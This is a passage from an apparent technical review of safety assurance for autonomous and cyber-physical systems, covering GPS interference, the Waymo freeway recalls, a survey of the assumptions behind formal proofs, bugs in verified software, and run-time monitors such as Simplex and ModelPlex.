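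The opposite error, a real aircraft that sends no signal, can go unnoticed for much longer. Aircraft also broadcast their positions through a separate system called ADS-B. *Secret Service anti-drone test accidentally sent D.C. flights urgent cockpit alerts* (Funk, 2025) reports that investigators found the Army helicopter in the January collision had broadcast no position for 730 days. Eight other helicopters in the same unit had not broadcast since 2023. The Army had permission to fly many missions around Washington with the broadcast switched off, so anyone tracking the helicopters could not have told a broken transmitter from one switched off by choice. Checking the equipment on the ground would have revealed the difference.

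Both kinds of error have prompted proposals for change. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section*, the bill would require resolution advisories to draw on at least two sources of data. This would help against a false reply only if the second source were independent. ADS-B broadcasts and TCAS replies often come from the same transponder and use the same radio band, so one interfering signal could affect both. The FAA is also studying how much radio interference from counter-drone equipment an airport can accept, and its *In the Spotlight* describes joint tests with the Transportation Security Administration in July 2026.

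### Satellite positioning

Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft. Jamming blocks them with radio noise, and spoofing imitates them. A jammed receiver usually reports that it has lost its position, so the crew know something is wrong, but a spoofed receiver may keep giving a false position without warning.

A false position also affects the terrain warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and may give false warnings or fail to warn of real terrain. ADS-B broadcasts the same false position to controllers and other aircraft. One bad input can break the assumptions of several safety systems at once, much as the faulty vane did on the 737 MAX.

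Interference has become more common. *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, Careen's presentation for the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reports that GPS signal-loss events have increased by 60% since 2023. This measure probably captures jamming better than spoofing, because a receiver that accepts a false signal hasn't lost its signal. The 60% figure may therefore leave out many silent failures.

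Other counts of GPS interference also depend heavily on the definition used. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency, recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, or about 1,700 a month, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026). The same article gives a separate working group's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month, more than the agency's total for 21 months. The two figures needn't conflict, because the first is a count of recorded events and the second is an estimate of affected flights, and one event can affect many flights. *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) reports that a single disruption on 9 November 2026, which officials suspect was jamming, affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands.

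Latvia recorded hundreds of GPS disruptions in its airspace, according to BNN.LV's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026). In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in November 2026 that spoofing, jamming and other attacks on aviation communications had delayed flights and put safety at risk. Its report, *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, concludes that the FAA needs to do more to prevent such attacks.

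None of these figures counts accidents. Careen stresses that aircraft have other ways to navigate and that losing GPS doesn't suddenly leave a crew unable to fly safely. It does give crews and controllers more work. Crews can notice a false position by comparing it with the aircraft's motion sensors or with ground-based radio beacons, and controllers can compare it with radar. IATA wants governments to keep the beacons until robust alternatives exist. Besides serving as a backup when GPS fails, the beacons help crews discover the failure, so more spoofing would go unnoticed if governments removed them.

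### Driverless cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, operates in 15 US metropolitan areas. It began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. A year later it had stopped all freeway rides, after its cars repeatedly drove into lanes closed for construction.

Waymo describes the first incidents in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a second filing, which covers the later incidents.

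| Dates in 2026 | Recorded entries | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones | Freeway limits until Waymo improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Freeway limits, a recall of 3,871 vehicles and new software |
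| 1 October to 6 November | At least 8 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Software update on 6 November |
| A few days later | 3 | Cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Second recall |

In effect, the driving software treated a lane as open unless it recognised a closure. This relied on the assumption that it would recognise closures, which proved false in the April failures. NHTSA's document lists two possible causes for the May failures, joined by "and/or": the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A proof about the perception network would not have prevented the second, which is a planning error.

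The remedy included better recognition of construction zones, a change in priorities and a rule that the car should slow down when it detects that it may be in one of these zones. The slowdown rule is sensible because the car can respond before it is certain, but it still depends on the software detecting something unusual. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and give remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It resumed freeway driving from 25 June, and all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

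The autumn entries show that these measures were not enough. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

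Reports differ on when the Burlingame incident occurred. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates it to 5 November, the day before the software update, but in the filing Wilkins describes, three cars entered closed lanes after the update. These may be separate incidents, or one of the dates may be wrong. Only an entry after the update would show that it had failed to solve the problem.

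In November Waymo filed two recalls on the same day, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and the second arose because cars had not stayed stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). In all these cases, a person or a row of cones temporarily overrode the normal rules of the road.

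The road authorities knew about the planned closures in Phoenix before any car arrived, and passengers, construction workers and police could see when a car was in the wrong place. Waymo also noticed quickly, since its safety committee met the day after the seven entries in May. But when a car's software didn't recognise a closure, it registered no failure. The filing describes cars driving through construction zones at speed, as they would on an open road.

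Potter reports Waymo's overall figures of 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Highway 101 incident. Even if the crash figures are correct, they can be a poor guide to how the cars handle closed freeway lanes, because public freeway rides had existed for only a year and most of the miles were probably on city streets. A good average can also hide particular situations that the system handles badly, as with the ACAS Xu prototype. A fair judgment of the closed-lane incidents would also require knowing how often human drivers enter closed lanes.

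The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban. Until then, the ban narrows the operating domain. According to a letter from NHTSA, Waymo made a similar change during an earlier recall over flooded roads, when it tightened the weather limits on its service while it developed a permanent remedy. In contract terms, both changes strengthen the assumption without changing the component. This works only if the company can tell whether the stronger assumption holds. A map reliably shows whether a road is a freeway, but a weather forecast may not show that one underpass has flooded.

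## Surveys and audits of what proofs assume

Researchers have also studied the assumptions behind formal proofs directly, by reading papers to see which ones are stated and by searching verified software for bugs.

### What 104 papers stated

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, whose formula connects a proof about a model to a claim about the real system, surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and run-time assurance. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Their method, grounded theory, comes from social science and develops categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance. They gave each assumption one or more tags, such as "sensing" or "timing", revised the tags until new papers fitted them, and sorted the 14 tags into four categories. They coded a sample of 10–20% twice to check for consistency. The 423 assumptions received 637 tags in total:

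| Category | What the assumptions concern | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | How the model simplifies the system, whether the model is valid, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Surroundings, people, faults, and outside resources such as simulators and risk maps | 19.0% |
| Physical | Laws of motion, actuators, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

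In the first row, system abstraction accounts for 35.5% of all tags and model validity for 14.3%, which leaves 4.0%, or about 25 tags, for everything the papers stated about the regularity and architecture of neural networks. The same subtraction in the second row leaves 1.9%, or about 12 tags, for faults and human behaviour combined. Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds would belong with the tags for faults and human behaviour.

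Many of the systems in the survey used neural networks, but researchers usually treated them as a more general model, such as a smooth function. The few explicit assumptions about the networks mostly concerned properties imposed in training, such as a limit on how quickly the output can change. Li and his co-authors point out that when such a guarantee fails, nobody can tell whether the network was responsible.

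Safety was the most common guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags. Safety often depends on perception, but perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than behind guarantees of performance or feasibility (that a solution exists within the constraints).

Yang and Ozay's 2021 paper on missing measurements is an exception. They prove safety on a condition that an engineer can use directly, which is that at most k readings are missing in any window of m. Suppose the distance sensor in the earlier braking example reports ten times a second and may miss at most two readings in any ten. The longest gap between readings is then 0.3 seconds. The car travels 6 m in that time, so the designer has to add 6 m to the braking distance instead of 2 m.

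### Guarantees that depend on the starting state

Assumptions about the starting state made up 6.0% of the tags. Li and his co-authors expected to find them behind feasibility guarantees, but also found a notable share behind safety and robustness guarantees. Many of those safety and robustness guarantees therefore hold only if the system starts inside a declared region.

Some assumptions about the starting state are unavoidable. A car travelling at 20 m/s that first detects an obstacle 10 m ahead will hit it whatever the controller does, so no valid safety guarantee can cover that starting state.

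The verifier's limits also narrow the region. In a closed-loop proof, a wider range of starting states widens the computed set of reachable states at every later step, until it includes an unsafe state that the real machine might never enter. Splitting the range into pieces helps but takes time, as it did for the racing car in the hallway. If that car's heading could also vary, and the verifier needed ten slices of heading for each interval of position, the work would grow tenfold.

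A proof from a small starting region can still be useful, but readers may think it covers more than it does. Two controllers can both be called "robust" even if their proofs cover starting regions that don't overlap. A proof about one turn also covers the next turn only if something guarantees that the car arrives there inside the same starting region.

### What the percentages leave open

Li and his co-authors state most of the survey's limits. Tagging involves judgement, and some assumptions tagged "system abstraction" may have belonged under sensing, perception or neural networks, so the 8.5% may be too low. Security research was outside the survey's scope, which partly explains why security made up only 1% of the guarantee tags. The keyword search probably favoured papers on modelling and verification over studies of perception or deployed systems.

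A share of tags also can't show how many papers left out an assumption they needed. A paper that states ten assumptions about its model and one about its sensor may have omitted nothing. An unstated assumption may still be true. Some assumptions go unstated because of page limits and writing habits, and the engineers who built a system may know its sensors far better than the paper suggests.

In *Modeling and Integrating Physical Environment Assumptions in Medical Cyber-Physical System Design*, Fu, Guo and colleagues attribute several recalls of medical devices in the United States to implicit assumptions about the physical environment. Finding out how often the assumptions behind a proof are false requires examining verified systems one by one. The most thorough audits of this kind concern conventional software.

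### Bugs around verified code

A distributed system runs on several servers that share data and must keep it consistent even when a server crashes or a message goes missing. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each one, a layer of unverified code connects the proved program to the network and the disk, and the proof assumes that this layer behaves as specified. They read the code and documentation, and ran the systems under simulated faults such as duplicated network packets and interrupted disk writes. They found 16 bugs:

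| System | Interface code | Specification | Verification tools | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

(One passage in the paper mentions four tool bugs, but the paper describes only three, and three gives the stated total.)

Of the 11 interface bugs, five involved communication, three involved the disk and three involved limits on resources such as memory. Nine of them could make a server crash or hang.

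Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. One lost message could block later updates, and a duplicate of an old message could overwrite newer data. The developers replied that consistency is guaranteed if the network has the communication properties they assumed. That is correct, but when the network lacks those properties, the claim is satisfied only vacuously, as described earlier, and the user can still get wrong data.

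One of Verdi's crashes happened inside code generated from the proved program. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, a function on another server ran out of memory. The proof covered the function's result but not the memory it needed.

The tool bugs are more alarming because they affect the proof itself. IronFleet's distribution combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed at startup. The build tool read the message giving the number of errors but not the later message about the crash, so it reported that every program had passed, including programs that asserted something false.

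The IronFleet specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. When Fonseca and his co-authors changed seven lines to disable the code that discards duplicate requests, the program still passed verification. The developers didn't consider this a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't include that property, but they added a comment noting the omission.

The last column of the table is the main evidence in favour of verification. Fonseca and his co-authors spent more than eight months on the study, searched specifically for errors in the protocols the servers use to coordinate, and found none. By contrast, they counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, with at least one in each system. Their explanation is that a verified component can violate a proved property only if its code contains a mistake and the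 specification or the verifier contains a matching one. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, also had no interface bugs.

The comparison with unverified systems is rough because those systems are mature products with many more features, and their bugs came from issue trackers rather than a deliberate search. Fonseca and his co-authors therefore warn against comparing totals. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Derek Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques using the same resources. The study doesn't make that comparison, so it can't show whether verification was the best use of the developers' time.

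The finding that bugs were concentrated at the interfaces also calls for some caution, because the study excluded bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware.

### A verified compiler under random tests

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and a compiler error can mean that a property proved for the original program doesn't hold for the compiled one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs.

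One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of the translation correct. Yang and colleagues found these faults in it:

- six bugs in the unverified front end, which silently produced wrong code;
- two bugs from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on a number that had to fit into 16 bits;
- a handful of crashes.

Fonseca and his co-authors put CompCert's total at 11, which fits this list.

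In one of the front-end bugs, an assumption outside the proof was false, and CompCert compared −1 with 0 or 1 incorrectly because it ignored the sign. The PowerPC bugs did less harm because another assumption outside the proof was true. CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject numbers that were too large, and it did.

Yang and his co-authors found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that rearranges a program to make it faster, after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had bugs there. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. This is stronger evidence for verification than the distributed systems provide, because the researchers ran the same random tests on verified and unverified compilers. CompCert's main developer responded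 to the bug reports by extending the proof to a part of the front end that had been assumed correct.

However, Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, which makes up most of a neural network's computation. The result therefore provides no evidence about the rounding problems that invalidated some neural network certificates.

### Testing the assumptions

Fonseca and his co-authors used their findings to build a toolkit that tests only the parts assumed correct in the proof. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs. This approach is practical because the interface code is typically a few hundred lines long, and the behaviour of the network and disk is documented. It is much harder to complete for a car with a neural controller, because the interface includes the camera, the brakes and the weather.

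*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) nevertheless proposes something similar for such machines. Engineers would test whether the whole system meets its explicit requirements and assumptions, instead of measuring only prediction accuracy. They can test only the assumptions that somebody has written down.

### Four recommendations and their uptake

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin recommend that authors do the following:

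1. **Starting states.** Say whether each guarantee depends on the starting state. If it does, give the shape and size of the starting region and show how the result changes with its size.
2. **Sensing and perception.** State the conditions the guarantee needs, such as limits on noise, delay and missing readings, or a minimum detection rate for objects that matter to safety. Show what happens when these conditions are tighter or looser.
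3. **Neural components.** Report a few numbers about the network, such as how quickly its output can change, how well calibrated it is and where its operating domain ends.
4. **Uncertainty.** Name each source of randomness and separate the risk from data collection from the risk during operation.

The second recommendation need not take much work to follow. For the braking car, the analysis is one sentence stating that each extra metre of sensor error means braking a metre earlier.

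For the fourth, they propose the form

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω (guarantee holds) ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the collection of data before deployment and Ω is chance during operation. Suppose α is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. If many teams each collected their own data and built the system, at least 95% of them would get one that keeps its guarantee on at least 99% of runs. A paper that reports only "95%" leaves the reader to guess whether one run in twenty may fail or one team in twenty may have an unreliable system. The test of vision-based systems by Peper and colleagues, described earlier, already separated the two, and Ruchkin was a co-author of that paper too.

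There is little sign that others have adopted the survey's recommendations, although it dates only from 2025. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey for the diagnosis that assumptions are usually informal and split between probabilistic and non-probabilistic forms, and uses this to argue for probabilistic contracts in systems that act on a language model's instructions. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) says that future work "may need to" document operational assumptions, uncertainty bounds and known limitations in a standard format. Ruchkin is one of its 11 authors, so this is hardly independent support.

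Some recent papers state their assumptions clearly. Miao and colleagues, for example, list as a numbered assumption that some perfect pairing of perception and controller would keep the system in its safe set. But control theory papers have long numbered their assumptions, and there is no evidence linking this one to the survey.

Conferences could make such reporting routine. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tells authors in a checklist reproduced in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) to state important assumptions and limitations in the abstract and introduction, and warns that reviewers will view a "No" answer unfavorably. But this rule is general and doesn't require authors to report a sensor's error bound or a set of starting states.

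The survey's tagged data are public, and anyone can use a form, *Collecting Papers on Assumptions and Guarantees in Cyber-Physical Systems*, to submit further examples and say what happens when an assumption fails. The survey is part of a project that runs until May 2030 with funding from the US National Science Foundation. In *CAREER*, Ruchkin promises a catalogue of typical assumptions, and methods for checking them before and during operation and for recovering when one fails. His team plans to try these methods on small racing cars, underwater vehicles and models of street traffic.

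## Monitors that check assumptions during operation

A run-time monitor is software that checks during operation whether an assumption still appears to hold, since a test before deployment can't show that it will still hold an hour into a trip. The monitor protects people only if the machine can respond safely when a check fails.

### Handing control to a backup

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It has four parts:

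- a primary controller, which may be a neural network that nobody has verified;
- a simpler backup controller;
- a monitor, which watches for an approaching violation;
- decision logic, which chooses the controller whose command reaches the actuators.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares pairing a primary controller with a backup to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that the backup only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again, not do the primary controller's job, so it can be simple enough to verify.

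The primary controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9g in May 2016. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

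The decision logic can use a region of safe states that engineers compute in advance, as with the Hamilton-Jacobi filter described earlier. Alternatively, it can simulate the backup's path at each step, as in the filter by Cosner and colleagues, and switch if that path comes too close to danger. Simulation works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but predictions become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they extend.

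In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for returning control to the neural controller, and retrains that controller during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance. The computer checks each path the backup proposes, and if a new path fails, the machine can follow the last one that passed. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) connects the switch to contracts by deriving each component's switching rule from that component's assumptions about its surroundings.

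### What the switch takes for granted

The monitor has to detect the problem while the backup can still help. A program that detects an error can often just stop, but a physical machine can't go back in time and try something else, as Mitsch and Platzer (2018) note in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*. A monitor that checks whether a car is at least a foot from the next one will raise the alarm too late to prevent a collision, so it has to check the stopping distance instead.

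In the earlier braking example, a monitor would have to detect the wet road at least 0.7 seconds before the controller would otherwise brake, so measuring the car's deceleration would come too late.

The backup must also not depend on the assumption that has just failed. Auto GCAS gets the aircraft's orientation from the inertial navigation system. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if that system failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Other monitors therefore check the subsystems Auto GCAS relies on, and it must not activate if any of those subsystems has failed. This prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection.

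False alarms can also lead people to switch a monitor off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the results to decide that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The system's requirements rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. A monitor for lift doors should instead tolerate more false alarms, because missing a person in the doorway is much worse than reopening the doors unnecessarily.

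### Comparing observed motion with the proved model

ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer (2016) present in *ModelPlex*, checks during operation whether the real machine still behaves like the model in the proof:

1. Engineers prove that every run of the model is safe.
2. ModelPlex derives a formula from the model that relates one set of measurements to the next. The formula is true if the model could have produced the second set from the first.
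3. The machine evaluates the formula at each sample.
4. If the formula is false, a fallback controller takes over.

For example, suppose the model is x′ = x² + x, where x′ is the rate at which x changes. If x is 2 now, it can only grow, so a next reading of 3 fits the model but 1.9 doesn't. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that, unlike ordinary Simplex monitors, these monitors come with a proof of correctness and check the whole model, not just the control decisions.

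Sensor error makes the check less sensitive. Suppose a car begins braking at 20 m/s and the model predicts a deceleration of 8 m/s². After 0.1 seconds its speed should be 19.2 m/s. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², it would be 19.5 m/s, and an exact speed sensor would reveal the difference. But if each reading may be wrong by 0.2 m/s, the monitor has to accept anything from 18.8 to 19.6 m/s, so it misses the wet road. Comparing readings 0.2 seconds apart would reveal it, but by then the car has travelled about 4 m. Mitsch and Platzer describe the general difficulty that a monitor must infer quantities it can't measure.

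The guarantee also depends on the kind of violation. If the primary controller proposes a command that the model doesn't allow, the fallback can replace it before it reaches the actuators, and the proof fully covers this case. A physical deviation such as wheel slip can be detected only at the next measurement. The theorem for this case assumes that the fallback starts from the last state that passed the check, but by then the machine has left that state. The conference version of *ModelPlex* adds that, without further constraints, the tests detect deviations only at the sampling points, and the fail-safe action is a best effort instead of a guarantee.

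### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

ModelPlex needs equations, which nobody has for camera images. A detector of unfamiliar inputs instead scores how much each image differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The score might be the distance to the nearest training images, measured in the network's internal values. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also flags more ordinary ones. At ten images a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every ten seconds on average.

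An unfamiliar image isn't necessarily dangerous. Ruchkin and colleagues observe that it is unclear how much an unusual picture of a stop sign undermines a proof that a car won't collide.

A related check looks for signs that the network is about to give a wrong answer. Păsăreanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* applies one to TaxiNet, the network that guides taxiing aircraft. A program called Prophecy learns which patterns in the network's internal values tend to accompany mistakes, such as one neuron outputting zero while another outputs a positive number. Of 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the check. After a set number of failed checks, the aircraft aborts taxiing and could hand control to the pilot.

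If a single failure triggered a handover and failures were independent, the aircraft would hand over within ten images 86% of the time. Requiring several failures reduces the interruptions but delays the response to a real fault.

Păsăreanu's other monitor uses the weakest assumption for TaxiNet, described earlier, and stops the aircraft if the sequence of estimates violates it. The monitor checks the network's output before the controller acts, so it can catch an error earlier than a filter on the commands. Stopping is safe on a taxiway, but the aircraft is of little use if it stops too often.

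### Combining monitors into one probability

A proof usually needs several assumptions, and a separate alarm for each doesn't show how much confidence the proof still deserves. Ruchkin and colleagues combine the monitors in three steps:

1. They verify the system and write the assumptions that the proof needs as a logical formula.
2. They build a monitor that estimates the probability of each assumption, and calibrate it. Calibration means that among all the moments when the monitor outputs 70%, the assumption holds in about 70%.
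3. They combine the outputs according to the formula. If the proof needs both of two assumptions, the simplest method multiplies them, so 90% and 80% give 72%.

Multiplying the probabilities of two assumptions treats them as independent. If the proof needs both and they tend to fail together, the product is too low, which errs on the safe side. With redundant sensors, where either one is enough, a shared cause of failure makes the estimate that at least one works too high. Two sensors that each work 90% of the time give a combined 99% if they fail independently, but only 90% if they always fail together because fog is the only thing that disables them. Ruchkin and colleagues prove error bounds only for the case in which two assumptions must both hold.

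The method was tested on two simulated systems, an underpowered car and an underwater vehicle. The car had to build up speed between two hills and reach the top within 110 steps. In some runs, the hill was steeper than assumed in the proof. The underwater vehicle followed a pipeline and counted as safe if it stayed 10 to 50 m from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. In a third of its runs, a fin could jam.

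The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. The ranking score is the probability that a monitor gives a safe moment a higher value than an unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Overconfidence is the most, in percentage points, that the stated confidence exceeded the actual rate of safety.

| Monitor | Hill car: ranking | Hill car: overconfidence | Underwater vehicle: ranking | Underwater vehicle: overconfidence |
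|---|---|---|---|---|
| State assumption only | 0.70 | 46 | 0.80 | 32 |
| Motion assumption only | 0.67 | 44 | 0.66 | 32 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 18 | 0.82 | 18 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | none | 0.83 | 14 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 57 | 0.92 | 22 |

Combining the monitors clearly helps, but the results are modest. With the product, the hill car's monitor still ranks a safe and an unsafe moment in the wrong order about 22% of the time. The last two methods also need data that record both monitors and both assumptions together, so engineers can't develop the monitors separately.

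Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily. This removed the product's overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but barely changed it for the hill car. The remaining errors occurred at confidence levels above 90%, where an operator would be most inclined to trust the monitor. They suggest using such a monitor as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety. They don't report warning times or the false-alarm rate at a particular threshold, both of which a designer would need to decide when to switch.

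### Tracing a violation to a component

An alarm about the whole system doesn't show which part to repair. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta gave the parts of a simulated car separate contracts. Perception had to place other cars in the correct lane, estimate their distance to within 2 m, and never report a car ahead as behind. Control had to brake whenever the estimates put a car ahead within the braking distance plus a margin. A model checker proved that these contracts, together with contracts for the surroundings, rule out crashes.

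Goyal and colleagues then checked the contracts against 288 runs of InterFuser, an existing neural driving system, on a three-lane highway in the CARLA simulator. The car crashed in 62 runs. They examined the last unbroken period of danger before each crash:

| What failed before the crash | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Perception and control | 51 |
| Perception only, and the car failed to brake when it should | 5 |
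| Control only | 1 |
| Perception only, but the car braked as required | 2 |
| No component | 3 |

In the last three crashes, another car hit the InterFuser car from behind and dragged it along. The definition of a crash should have excluded these cases. Splitting control into a planner and a braking decision located the faults more precisely. Of the 52 control failures before crashes, 41 involved both parts.

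These contracts work better for diagnosis than for warning. The perception component violated its contract in 169 runs, so at least 107 of those runs ended without a crash. As a crash alarm, the contract would have given false alarms in nearly half of the 226 runs that ended safely.

The warning would also have come late. The car still had enough room to stop at some moment during the final period of danger in only one of the 62 crashes. This test treats the car in front as stationary, so some of the other crashes may have been avoidable. But InterFuser detects nothing beyond 20 m, and at the assumed braking rate a car travelling faster than about 49 km/h needs more than 20 m to stop.

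Goyal and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that their assumptions about the surroundings were correct. They infer this from the absence of failures during the final periods of danger, but the contracts that state these assumptions apply only when the car starts from a safe condition. That almost never happened in these periods, so the surroundings satisfied the contracts vacuously. Over the full runs, dangerous cut-ins by other cars broke one of these contracts 146 times. A cut-in just before the final period could have made a crash unavoidable whatever the components did.

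Checking the perception contract also requires the simulator's true positions, so a real car could monitor only whether its controller brakes when its own estimates indicate danger.

### A guarantee that weakens with the evidence

The monitors above give a yes or no, or a single probability. The 2025 method by Peper and colleagues gives both the proved probability of safety and the probability that the model behind it is still valid in a new environment. To compute the second, they divide the possible states into small tiles. They use data from the new environment to work out which perception error rates are plausible in each tile, then draw many sets of such rates at random. A tile's confidence is the share of these sets that falls inside the intervals used in the proof. They report the median confidence over all tiles.

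In the first experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. In four datasets from the familiar environment, every run succeeded and the confidence was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with a constant bias in the estimates, the success rate ranged from 2.5% to 50.5%, and the confidence was 0.0000 in all ten. Any threshold between 0 and 65% therefore produced no false alarms and no misses.

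The test was easy because Peper and colleagues left out the environments with smaller biases, which they couldn't clearly label as familiar or changed. A gradual change of that kind is harder to notice in practice, and the experiment doesn't show how the confidence would respond to it.

The median is also weaker than what the theorem requires, which is that the error rates in all the tiles lie inside their intervals at once. With a median of 75%, half the tiles may have less than 75% confidence. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data made the worst-case figure too low to be useful. The median distinguishes familiar environments from very different ones, but it is not the probability that the whole model is valid.

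The proved safety figure also depends heavily on tile size. For the same agent, it rose from 3.6% with tiles 1.0 wide to 99.98% with tiles 0.5 wide, while the confidence fell from 46% to 41%. In the second experiment, a car used a camera to climb a hill, and the proved probability of success was 99.91%. In the starting states reported for this result, the car was already close to the goal and moving towards it at nearly full speed.

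A run-time version would have to get the true positions that the method needs from another sensor.

### What a monitor cannot detect

A monitor computes its output from what the machine observes, so it gives the same output in any two situations that produce the same observations. If one situation is safe and the other isn't, the monitor must either raise a false alarm in the safe one or miss the violation in the unsafe one, however good its software is.

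Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s and its distance sensor always reads 5 m too long. The sensor reports 40, 38 and 36 m at intervals of 0.1 seconds, while the true distances are 35, 33 and 31 m. Each reading is 2 m less than the last, as expected at 20 m/s, so a monitor that compares successive readings accepts them all. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag a normal-looking reading of 40 m either. Only an independent measurement of the distance would reveal the error.

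A monitor for the TaxiNet assumption has the same blind spot as in the earlier gust example. Some quantities can also be measured only when the machine acts. Driving at constant speed reveals very little about how well a car's tyres grip, so the car would have to brake lightly to measure it.

### What safety standards require

Standards bodies have begun to accept monitoring as part of the safety case. Hobbs and colleagues report that ASTM, a standards organisation, based F3269, its first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, on the Simplex architecture. A second edition allows other kinds of filter. Developers can use such a standard to put most of the verification effort into the monitor, the backup and the decision logic, so that the primary controller need not meet requirements written for simpler software.

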